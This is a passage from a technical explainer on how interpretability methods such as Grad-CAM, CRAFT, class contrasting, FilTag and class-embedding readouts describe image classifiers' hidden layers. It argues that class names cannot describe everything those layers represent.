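# What explanations based on training classes miss in a neural network's hidden layers

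## Classifiers, hidden features and the questions an explanation can answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. These labels are called its training classes because people trained the program on pictures they had already sorted under them. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers, with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The layers between the picture and the label are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer produces for a picture are its intermediate representation of that picture.

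Training sets a neural network's weights, so nobody knows in advance what its hidden layers compute. Researchers have developed many methods for finding out, and a good share of them explain part of a hidden layer by how it affects the training classes, such as whether it counts towards "dog" or against "horse". These explanations may not cover everything in a hidden layer. A network whose training classes are all animal names may well respond to fur, wheels or daylight, which are not among those classes.

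### From pixels to probabilities

This example uses an imaginary classifier with ten classes, all animals: dog, cat, horse, cow, sheep, bear, deer, rabbit, frog and snake. It has the architecture of ResNet-50, a network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier receives a photograph of a dog standing on grass beside a parked car. The photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers.

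The first hidden layer slides 64 filters across this grid. A filter is a small block of weights. Here it covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it has 147 weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and, after some rescaling, sets negative results to zero. The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's activation map. If the weights form a light-above-dark pattern, the map has high values along the roof of the car and values near zero over plain sky.

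Later filters do the same to the maps from the layer before, so they can respond to combinations, such as many short edges side by side, which is roughly what fur looks like up close. The maps get smaller and more numerous through the layers, from 256 maps of 56 by 56 to 2,048 maps of 7 by 7. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, describe a progression in what filters respond to, from colours, patterns and shapes in the early layers to kinds such as "horse" in the later ones. Each filter counts as one unit of its layer. In a layer without a spatial grid, a unit is a single neuron with a single value.

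At the end the network averages each of the 2,048 maps, and the averages form the last hidden vector, h. Most of the layout goes at this point: h may register that there is a wheel somewhere, but hardly where. One more multiplication turns h into ten scores, one per class:

z = Wh + b

W is a table of weights with one row for each class and one column for each unit, and b holds one constant per class. To get the score, or logit, for "dog", the network multiplies every entry of h by the matching entry in the dog row, sums the products and adds the dog constant. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. If "dog" has a logit of 6, "cat" a logit of 4 and the other eight animals 0, the probabilities are about 87% for dog, 12% for cat and 0.2% for each of the rest.

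ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, meaning that it is built from sliding filters. Vision transformers compute their last hidden vector differently. The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 squares for a photograph of this size. A learned linear map turns each square into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in the smallest model. An extra vector that doesn't correspond to any square, the class token, joins the sequence. In each of that model's 12 layers, self-attention adds to every vector a weighted mixture of information from the whole sequence. The square with the dog's ear can therefore draw on the square with the car door from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so a convolutional network combines distant parts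 of the picture only in later layers. The final state of the class token serves as h.

In either kind of network, a property of the picture, such as fur or a wheel, sometimes has its own unit, but it may not. Yang, Kim and Joo (2022), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, got very poor descriptions when they tried to describe filters in words from each filter's own activations alone, and suspected that many filters capture a visual feature jointly. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, also report work in which a weighted combination of filters represented a concept better than any single filter did.

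Both cases can be described by a direction, which is a list v of 2,048 weights, one for each unit. Multiplying each entry of h by the matching weight and adding the results gives a single number. If that number is high for furry things and low for everything else, v is a fur direction. A fur unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A feature is a pattern the network responds to, whether it is carried by one unit or by a direction across many. A concept is a property that people can name or recognise, such as "striped" or "indoors". Whether a given feature matches any concept has to be tested.

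### What training leaves open

Training starts from random weights. The training program shows the network a labelled photograph, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, then repeats this millions of times. For a classifier, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which is about 0.14 for the dog at 87%. That probability depends only on the ten logits, so the formula contains no term for fur or for anything else about how the hidden layers compute h.

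For any invertible matrix Q, replacing h by Qh and W by WQ⁻¹ leaves the logits unchanged, because (WQ⁻¹)(Qh) + b = Wh + b. Every photograph therefore gets the same probabilities, though each unit of the new last layer may be a mixture of all the old ones. This matters to anyone who wants to label single units. *Network Dissection* (2017) tested rotations, which are one kind of Q, and reports that rotating a layer's axes can destroy the match between units and nameable concepts while the layer separates the classes as well as before.

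In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full range of solutions for networks simple enough to solve on paper, with two layers and no step that sets negative values to zero. For a task that involved placing items in a small hierarchy, they chose weights that solve it perfectly and make the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant when plotted. If the weights must also be as small as possible, the training data alone determine the similarities between hidden vectors. Networks that have to withstand noise in their weights need representations constrained in this way, but networks can withstand noise in the input or do well on new examples without them. Simulations with nonlinear networks gave the same results. A good test score is therefore weak evidence about what the hidden layers contain.

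The same thing happens in networks trained in the ordinary way. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two small networks trained to learn the same elliptical boundary. Both reached an accuracy of about 0.99, but their hidden neurons drew visibly different lines. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a more dramatic example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their two networks output the same picture of a skull, one after an open-ended evolutionary search and the other after conventional training. When they displayed every hidden neuron as an image, the two sets of images had little in common. Each network draws a single picture and classifies nothing, so the pair proves that networks with the same output can differ internally, but not how much large classifiers do.

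According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), however, models with identical behaviour have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible linear map plus a shift, given certain nondegeneracy assumptions. When this holds, anything a weighted sum can read from one model's final layer can also be read that way from the other's, and only the assignment of information to individual units is arbitrary. The result covers only the final layer, and it depends on the assumptions because ten logits alone cannot determine 2,048 hidden values.

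### Three questions about one photograph

People who ask for an explanation of a network may want different things. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, separated explanations of processing, which answer "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", from explanations of representation, which answer "What information does the network contain?" They compared processing to a program's execution trace and representation to its data structures. Later overviews keep this division, including *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, also distinguish the features a model uses from the task-irrelevant ones its hidden layers represent anyway.

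Suppose an investigator has examined the ten-animal network and the photograph with care.

The network gave this output because h lined up better with the dog row of W than with the row of any other animal, which made the dog logit the highest. In terms of classes, the explanation for this output is "dog".

A researcher who reads along different directions in the last hidden layer, h, finds that it represents fur, grass, a wheel, and that the scene is outdoors.

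To find out which of these the network uses, she subtracts the fur component from h (replacing h with h − (v·h)v, where v is scaled to length one), and the dog logit falls from 6 to 1. Doing the same for grass, wheel and outdoors leaves all ten logits nearly unchanged, so she concludes that the network uses fur.

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A heatmap, which colours the pixels that mattered most for a decision, might mark the dog's flank. This reasonably answers why the output was "dog", but not whether the network used the fur, the brown colour or the outline. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) points out that with heatmaps in general, a person still has to work out which features the highlighted region contains.

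The investigator could also have found that removing grass sharply lowered the dog logit while removing fur had no effect on it, and the label would have been just as correct. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) collects cases of this kind from real classifiers. One prize-winning system recognised boats by the water around them and horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. Other networks told wolves from huskies mainly by the snow.

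A network trained on ten animals might still hold some trace of a wheel, and Hermann and Lampinen give some reason to expect this. They trained networks, including ResNet-50, to classify synthetic images by shape, texture or colour, while the other two properties varied independently of the label. Training weakened the irrelevant properties but did not remove them. A separate predictor, trained afterwards on the frozen hidden layers, could still recover them more often than chance. The properties were therefore decodable, though this alone does not show that the network used them.

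A feature's prominence in a layer does not show how much the network uses it either. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that had to report an easy property and a hard property of its input, and reported both perfectly on new examples. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over half of the variation in activity and the hard one for around 5%. Ranking features by their share of the variation would put the hard property far down the list, even though reporting it was half of the network's task.

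Lampinen and colleagues follow a stricter usage from neuroscience, in which a pattern of activity represents something only if people can reliably decode that information from it and if intervening on the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. By that standard, the layer represents fur, but the wheel is merely decodable. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it affects how much there is to explain. Under the stricter usage, a hidden layer represents fewer things, all of which affect the output, so class names seem more adequate than under the looser one.

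### Class names and outside concepts

A class-focused explanation interprets a part of the network, or a part of the picture, by how it relates to the training classes. Examples include the statement "This unit raises the dog logit" and a heatmap for "dog". An outside concept is one that an explanation uses but that is not among the network's training classes. Whether a concept is outside depends on the network. "Wheel" is an outside concept for the ten-animal classifier, but the 1,000 ImageNet classes on which He and colleagues trained ResNet-50 include one for car wheels.

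The practical case for outside concepts comes largely from people who must examine a network they did not build. Yang and colleagues had in mind an auditor who has no access to the training data and is looking for hidden biases that nobody thought to include in a list of labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) shows the kind of vocabulary this work needs, with labels for hidden units that cover colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes.

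One can defend two claims here, one much weaker than the other. The weaker claim is that class names can explain why a network gave its output but describe only part of what its hidden layers represent. Showing this for a given network only requires finding features in those layers that no class name or combination of class names describes. The wheel feature would be enough, on the looser usage of "represent".

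The strong claim, that nobody can understand hidden features at all without concepts from outside the training classes, has to rule out every other way of understanding them. One alternative is to describe a feature by its effects across classes. For example, a direction might raise the logits for dog, cat, bear and rabbit and lower those for frog and snake. That description uses only class names, and a reader might well guess from it that the direction has to do with fur, although the guess then supplies the outside concept. Another alternative is to look at the photographs that activate a unit most strongly and see what they share, without putting it into words. Whether this counts against the strong claim depends on how broadly "concept" is defined. If recognising a property is enough to have the concept, the viewer is already using one, which makes the claim easier to defend but less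 informative.

Gilpin and colleagues point out that any network can be explained completely by printing all its weights and operations. For a ResNet, by their figures, this means about 50 million learned numbers and some 10 billion operations per image. The printout contains no outside concepts, and someone with enough patience could use it to predict every output. They would not call it interpretable, because they require an interpretable description to be simple enough for a person to follow, in a vocabulary that means something to that person. The strong claim is plausible only if "understand" also requires interpretability in this sense, and even then it needs an argument that the vocabulary must come from outside the class list.

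## How class-focused explanations work

Researchers use the training class in several ways to produce class-focused explanations. They may trace the class's score back to make a heatmap, use the class to choose which images to study, name a filter after it, or look at its row in the final weight matrix.

### Heatmaps for a chosen class

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave a recipe for heatmaps that works on a wide range of convolutional networks without retraining them. The user runs a photograph through the network and picks a class c. The method takes the logit of that class, yᶜ, and the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, Aᵏ, where k numbers the filters. It then computes how fast yᶜ would rise if the value at row i and column j of map k rose slightly. This is the gradient ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and its average over all Z positions of the map is the weight of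 filter k for class c:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps. The ReLU step sets negative totals to zero, because the user wants the regions that count for the class:

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

In the ten-animal classifier, the network computes the logits by averaging each of the last maps and multiplying the averages by W, so the weights for "dog" are the dog row of W, apart from a constant factor. Suppose a filter that responds to fur has a dog weight of 2 and one that responds to wheels has a dog weight of −0.5. Over the dog's flank, the fur map reads 3 and the wheel map 0, which gives 6. Over the car, the fur map reads 0 and the wheel map 4, which gives −2, and the ReLU changes this to 0. The heatmap therefore highlights the dog but not the car. A "cat" heatmap uses the same maps with the cat row of W.

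The class label enters the calculation only through the choice of yᶜ. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that yᶜ could be any quantity with a gradient, such as the score of a word in a caption. The method therefore doesn't require a training class, but a classifier's logits are the obvious choice.

Grad-CAM is good at separating the evidence for one class from the evidence for another. On a photograph with a cat and a boxer dog, it marked only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer". Guided Backpropagation, an older method that traces gradients back to the pixels and drops the negative ones along the way, gave nearly identical pictures for the two classes. Selvaraju and colleagues also drew boxes around the largest bright region of each heatmap and compared them with boxes drawn by people. The network, VGG-16, had been trained on labels for whole images, without any boxes. With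 Grad-CAM, it got the class or the box wrong on 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% with plain pixel gradients. VGG-16 misclassified 30.4% of the images, so the Grad-CAM box was right for about 62% of those it classified correctly.

A heatmap can look convincing and still have little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random ones. They worked block by block, starting from the output, and recomputed the heatmaps each time. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly did, even when no trained weights remained. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps to get finer detail.

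Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of the network, a person could still make out the bird from the test photograph in the map. But the signs of the map's values were already scrambled, and its rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when signs were included. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the multiplication lets the shape of the input show through whatever the weights are.

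In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks then did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. Such a map can't explain how images relate to classes, because the shuffled labels have no relation to the images. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps like this to the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained model nor training data.

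*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this and reports that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Its test used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, so a good heatmap would differ from an outline of everything in view. On these images, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation marked the right object, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation may therefore be more useful than it seemed in 2018, though the 2018 result stands for the images used there.

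Researchers still run the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the heatmaps of a vision transformer called HiT and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomising the weights. Passing the check shows that a map depends on the weights, but it doesn't establish that the map is correct, since nobody has the correct map to compare it with.

### Concepts extracted one class at a time

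*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) argues that a heatmap shows where in an image the evidence for a prediction lies, but not what that evidence is. CRAFT and its predecessor, ACE (Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019), are meant to identify that evidence by collecting many images of one class and looking for patterns that recur in the hidden layer.

ACE cuts the images of a class into segments, resizes each segment to the network's input size and fills the area around it with a fixed value. It then runs the segments through the network and clusters their activations at a chosen layer. It discards clusters that look unrepresentative, such as those whose segments all come from one image. ACE scores each remaining cluster by how strongly the class output responds when the activations move in that cluster's direction. It therefore uses the class label twice, first to select the images and then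 to score the clusters.

CRAFT changes each of these steps. It selects the images that the network assigns to the class, even if the network is wrong, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It uses rectangular crops instead of filled-in segments, because the filling can affect the activations. It also replaces clustering, which puts each segment into exactly one group, with non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets a crop contain several patterns in different amounts.

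Suppose there are three crops and a layer with three units. The activations form a matrix A with one row per crop. The factorisation looks for a small number of patterns, here two, such that every row of A is a sum of patterns in non-negative amounts:

| Crop | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Amount of pattern 1 | Amount of pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's flank | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
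| Paws in grass | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Pattern 1 is (2, 1, 0) and pattern 2 is (0, 1, 3). Doubling pattern 1 gives the flank, and adding the two patterns gives the paws: (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3). Each pattern is a direction in the layer, and unit 2 is part of both. If U holds the amounts and the columns of V hold the patterns, then A ≈ UVᵀ. With thousands of units and crops the match is only approximate, and an algorithm looks for the U and V that minimise the sum of squared errors. Because no amount can be negative, one pattern can't cancel another out, which tends to produce patterns that a person can recognise as parts of a scene.

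CRAFT uses the class again when it measures how much each pattern matters. It multiplies the amount of each pattern by a random number between 0 and 1, passes the altered activations through the rest of the network and measures the class output. A pattern's score, its total Sobol index, is the share of the output's variance that would remain on average if every other pattern stayed fixed. If pattern 1 can add up to 3 to the dog logit and pattern 2 up to 1, and the two effects simply add, the indices are 9/10 and 1/10. Fel and colleagues checked these scores by deleting patterns in order of importance. The logit changed faster than when they ordered the patterns by the kind of score ACE uses.

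For the class "chain saw", the patterns looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The method also helped explain an odd mistake, in which a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential patterns were dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. In both cases the factorisation produced only directions and crops, and a person named the patterns by looking at the crops. The class determines which images the method uses and how it ranks the patterns, but most of the names are already concepts from outside the training classes.

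When a pattern is hard to recognise, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer to find finer patterns. Fel and colleagues asked people to spot an intruder among five crops, four of which shared a pattern. Lay participants succeeded 61% of the time with the original patterns and 67% with the finer ones. Machine-learning experts went from 70% to 75%, which was not a significant gain.

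The more informative experiment in *CRAFT* tested whether explanations help people predict what a network will do. Participants studied some images along with the network's outputs and explanations, then guessed its output on new images. With a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, participants given CRAFT's explanations were right 95.5% of the time in the last of three sessions, against 62.9% for the baseline group. Averaged over the sessions, their accuracy was 1.53 times the baseline, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM and 1.15 for ACE. On a task with fossil leaves, CRAFT's ratio was only slightly higher than that of the best heatmaps, 1.15 against 1.13. On red foxes and kit foxes, no method helped, and the accuracy of CRAFT's group was 0.87 times the baseline. So extracting concepts for a class can help a lot when the network relies on something visible and unexpected, but much less when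 two classes differ in fine detail.

### Contrasting two classes

Fine distinctions are hard partly because similar classes share most of their evidence. Patterns that explain "Siberian husky" will mostly explain "Alaskan malamute" too. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) extended the approach from explaining why a network predicted class A to explaining why it predicted A and not B.

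Their method takes up to 60 images that the network assigns to a single class. It estimates how much the activations at each position in a hidden layer contribute to the class logit, drops the positions with a negative contribution, and scales the remaining activations by their contribution. It then factorises the result into six patterns and illustrates each with the image crop that matches it best. It uses the class score before the factorisation, whereas ACE and CRAFT use it afterwards.

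Herdt and Otero Baguer tested whether the six crops show what the network needs for a class by stacking them into one image and checking whether the network assigned it to that class. With a ResNet-50 and its last convolutional layer, this worked for 94.1% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some crops might already show the class because they came from images of it, so Herdt and Otero Baguer repeated the test using only crops from images that the network had assigned to other classes. It still worked for 71.0%. For example, the network classified one stacked image as a basketball, although the crops came from images it had labelled balloon, racket, volleyball, wooden spoon and rugby ball. At an earlier layer, where the patterns may be easier to interpret, the two figures were 56.3% and 30.0%.

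The malamute was one of the failures. In a variant of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, its six crops gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 0.37 and "malamute" only 0.14. Herdt and Otero Baguer then trained a small linear classifier to separate hidden vectors that support malamute from those that support husky. The classifier computes z = w·x + b for the vector x at each position, and they replaced x with max(z, 0)·x. This sets vectors on the husky side to zero and gives more weight to those that most clearly support malamute. They factorised again, and the new crops gave "malamute" a probability of 0.50. Three of the new patterns were dog feet on grass, plain grass and the tops of human heads, none of which has anything to do with the breed.

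They then pasted a person into 60 images that the network had classed as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and the average probability of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. Pasting in a black patch instead lowered both slightly. This is decent evidence that the network uses people as a cue for malamutes, although the person came from a single image that the network had already classed as a malamute.

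Moving activations along the direction w should also change the network's output. Herdt and Otero Baguer took images of class B, pushed their activations along w towards class A and checked whether the output switched to A with an average probability of at least 0.1. It switched for 34.3% of the class pairs they tried in the ordinary ResNet-50 and 29.1% in a smaller ResNet-34. The figure was 79.5% for the attack-resistant ResNet-50 and 69.4% for a network that finds tumours in tissue samples. These figures are generous, because they tried ten push sizes and counted the best one. In an ordinary classifier, then, pushing activations along a direction that separates two classes in a hidden layer often fails to switch the output from one class to the other.

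*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) extracts ten patterns for a class, as CRAFT does, but scores each by its effect on the margin between two logits, M = z_a − z_b. It uses Integrated Gradients instead of Sobol indices, which don't show whether a pattern raises or lowers a score. If a pattern adds 5 to the beagle logit and 6 to the English foxhound logit, a method based only on the beagle logit ranks it highly. Its effect on the margin between beagle and foxhound is −1, so it counts against "beagle" in that comparison.

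Visser and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in a ResNet-50, which came from images classed as beagles but favoured the foxhound. Another pattern mattered a lot for "beagle" in general but little for the choice between beagle and foxhound. Over 202 pairs of classes, deleting the two patterns their method ranked highest moved the margin between the classes in the predicted direction more than deleting random patterns did. The improvement over ordinary single-class rankings was clearest for patterns that favour the rival class. Visser and colleagues caution against relying on the exact size of the scores, because the factorisation loses some of the activations.

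*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) also compares a class with all the others at once. It looks for a set of units in the last hidden layer that guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other units take. No unit can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. For example, if three units have values between 0 and 1, their dog weights minus their cat weights might be 3, −1 and 0.5. If the first unit has the value 0.9, it puts "dog" ahead by 2.7. The other two can reduce that lead by at most 1, so the first unit is enough to keep "dog" ahead of "cat". The method repeats this calculation for every other class and then traces the chosen units back to the pixels as a heatmap. Unlike most explanations of networks, this one comes with a proof, but the proof requires the units to have an upper limit, and ReLU units, such as those in ResNet-50, have none.

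### Naming filters after classes

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters* (Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues, 2022) presents FilTag, a method intended to give explanations that non-experts can understand. FilTag runs labelled images through the network and scales the activations in each layer to between 0 and 1. It then averages each filter's activation map into one number per image, and averages those numbers over all the images of a class. In each layer, it tags the filters with the highest averages for a class, either the top k or the top q per cent, with that class's name. FilTag takes the classes from the labels that people gave the images and does not use the network's logits.

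When each class was used to tag only its best filter in each layer of VGG-16, one filter in the last convolutional layer received the tags "table lamp", "yurt" and "lampshade". Another received "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander". A reader can guess that the first responds to a trapezoid and the second to yellow and black. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 100 filters by hand and judged that the tags had something in common in 88 of them. They did not separately test whether the filters respond to what the tags suggest.

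The tags can also help explain the network's mistakes. VGG-16 labelled a picture of a graduate "academic gown" when the official label was "mortarboard". Filters with both tags were active, which fits a photograph that shows both a gown and a mortarboard. When the network mistook an old computer for a cash machine, the active filters mostly had the tag "cash machine", followed by "screen" and "CD player".

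Nguyen and colleagues also report that the correct class was among the 50 most frequent tags of the active filters in 80% of cases. This result is less impressive than it sounds because they let each class tag a quarter of the filters, so the average filter carried 250 of the 1,000 class names. They acknowledge that so many tags make a filter harder to interpret, and that class names leave out parts such as ears and wings. With few tags per filter, FilTag quickly shows which classes activate a given filter, and it needs only the labelled images.

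### Reading hidden states with the classifier's own weights

A vision transformer makes a more direct reading possible. All its layers work on vectors of the same length, so the table of weights that turns the final class token into logits can also multiply any vector from an earlier layer. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, borrowed this idea from research on language models, where the same step gives scores for words. They call the table E and compute

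p = Ex

for the vector x of any image patch after any layer. They treat each row of E as the network's prototype of its class. The vector p then contains a score for every class, as if the network had to classify the picture from that one patch at that point. The class label comes in through the rows of E, which training fitted to the labels.

To measure how well a patch points to the correct class, they sort the scores from high to low and note the index of the correct class, counting from 0. The identifiability score is

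r = 1 − index / number of classes

If the correct class has index 49 among 1,000, it is in fiftieth place and r = 1 − 49/1,000 = 0.951. A score of 1 means the correct class came first. This is a demanding standard, since even at 0.951, 49 wrong classes rank above the right one for that patch.

In the last layer of ViT-B/32, which cuts pictures into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, 60.73% of patches had a perfect score of 1. The share was 72.58% in a deeper model and 90.35% in a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a data set with only 100 classes and so about a tenth as many wrong answers. Only the final class token goes through E, so the patches are not directly trained to predict a class. Yet the number of pictures with at least one perfect-scoring patch was higher than the number the network classified correctly, so some misclassified pictures must have had the right answer in one of their patches.

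Vilas and colleagues compared patches on the object with patches in the background, using images with outlines around the objects. Object patches matched the correct class earlier and more often. By the last layer of ViT-B/32, however, the object's class also ranked first for 56.24% of background patches, compared with 71.91% of object patches. Self-attention could have carried the information from object patches to background patches, and when they blocked attention between patches, the overall rate dropped from 60.73% to 0.12%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 38.68% of background patches still matched the object's class after they removed all the object patches from the input. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the prototypes include typical surroundings.

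A more common way to look for classes in a hidden layer is a linear probe, a separately trained predictor that takes weighted sums of the layer's values. The network may not use the information a probe decodes, but it does use E to score classes. Vilas and colleagues argue that their readout is therefore better at finding features relevant to classification. They trained probes for every patch position and layer of ViT-B/32 and found that the probes were often more accurate than E at naming the class in the inner layers. But the probes' scores did not significantly predict which patches the network needed. Using their own method to rank patches, the researchers could remove up to 60% of the least important ones without losing accuracy.

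The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the comparison was uneven. The ranking used E to read the class token at each layer, then used gradients to estimate how much the correct class would gain from more attention to each patch. It did not use the identifiability scores. The probes had no gradients, which may explain some of the ranking's advantage. The readout is still practical because it needs no training, and it is well suited to showing at which layer and in which parts of the picture a class begins to emerge.

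In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. To see what had changed inside, they applied the final classifier to the class token after every layer and noted the first layer where the correct class ranked highest. Among pictures where this happened at all, it happened earlier in the fine-tuned models than in the original. The shift was smaller for models fine-tuned on noisy pictures. Fine-tuning on blur gave almost no protection against noise, and vice versa.

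## Why class names cannot describe a whole hidden layer

All of these methods describe a hidden layer by its effect on the class scores, or by the classes of the images that activate it. This description can be incomplete for four reasons. A layer may have more directions than the network has classes. One feature may contribute to many classes. A feature may represent something finer-grained than any class, such as a texture or a background. And a unit may activate when something is absent from the image. Each reason is open to a different objection, and some of these objections are stronger than others.

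An invented network with three classes and four features in its last hidden vector is small enough to work through by hand. Each feature has its own unit, the constants b are all zero, and the weights W are these:

| Class | Fur | Wheel | Grass | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sheep | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a photograph shows some fur and nothing else that the network responds to, so its activations are (1, 0, 0, 0). The logits are 2 for dog, 2 for sheep and 0 for car, and softmax turns them into about 46.8%, 46.8% and 6.3%. A second photograph shows more fur and also a wheel, with activations (2, 1, 0, 0). Its logits are 4, 4 and 2, which give exactly the same probabilities. Anyone who sees only the probabilities can't tell that the second photograph has a wheel.

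### More directions than classes

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If wᵢ is the row of W for class i, then for any two classes

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ) = exp((wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + bᵢ − bⱼ)

With K classes, the differences between the last class's score and each of the other K − 1 scores determine all the remaining differences, so the probabilities depend on at most K − 1 directions of h. In the example there are two. Dog minus sheep has the weights (0, 0, −1, 0), so only grass separates those classes. Dog minus car has the weights (2, −2, 0, 0), so only the difference between fur and wheel separates those. Text has no effect on the probabilities, and neither does an equal rise in fur and wheel, which is how the two photographs differ.

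The null space of a layer is the set of directions along which activations can change without changing the output. ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers in its last hidden vector and 1,000 classes, so at least 2,048 − 999 = 1,049 dimensions have no effect on its probabilities. For the ten-animal classifier, the minimum is 2,039. ViT-B has only 768 numbers in its last hidden vector, so with 1,000 classes this calculation does not guarantee that it has any such dimensions.

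This argument covers only the last hidden vector. One step earlier, ResNet-50 has 2,048 maps of 7 by 7, or 100,352 numbers, and averaging each map removes 98,304 dimensions that describe only where things are. Before that, the network has nonlinear steps, so whether a change matters can depend on the input. If a later unit computes max(0, fur − 3), raising fur from 1 to 2 has no effect, but raising it from 4 to 5 raises the unit's output by 1. Bradshaw (2026), in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, distinguishes changes that have no effect at one particular input from changes that have no effect at any input. For a smooth model with few outputs, there are always many changes that have no effect at a typical input, though there may be none that have no effect at any input.

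The best objection to the dimension argument is that hidden vectors may not vary along the spare directions. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that as training continues, the last-layer vectors of training images from the same class cluster more tightly around their average. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) defines the limiting case, in which the variation within each class shrinks to zero and the class averages sit at the corners of a regular simplex. With three classes, the simplex is an equilateral triangle, which fits in a plane. In general, K corners fit in K − 1 dimensions. Class names would therefore completely describe the last hidden vector in a fully collapsed network.

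A classifier can also work without having more last-layer dimensions than classes. In experiments from *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), a ResNet-18 with as many last-layer dimensions as classes, and W fixed in advance as a simplex, used over 20% less memory and did as well on new images.

The count shows that the layer can hold content that class names can't describe, but not that it does. Collapse doesn't rule out such content, because real networks only approach that limit and the 2020 measurements are of training images. An unfamiliar image can still change h in a direction along which it hardly varied during training.

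### Features that serve many classes

In the example, fur has a weight of 2 for dog and 2 for sheep, so its class-focused description is "dog, sheep". On ImageNet, which has over a hundred breeds of dog, the description of a fur feature would be very long. It would be a list of classes, like the tags FilTag gives to filters, and not a name for the feature.

Text is a worse case, because it raises every logit by the same amount. A method that works on raw logits, such as Grad-CAM, counts it as evidence for dog, sheep and car alike. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) describe the general problem in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding any function g of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, which can be anything. *Understanding Invariance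 via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) adds that training therefore does not push a classifier to link such shared shifts to image features systematically.

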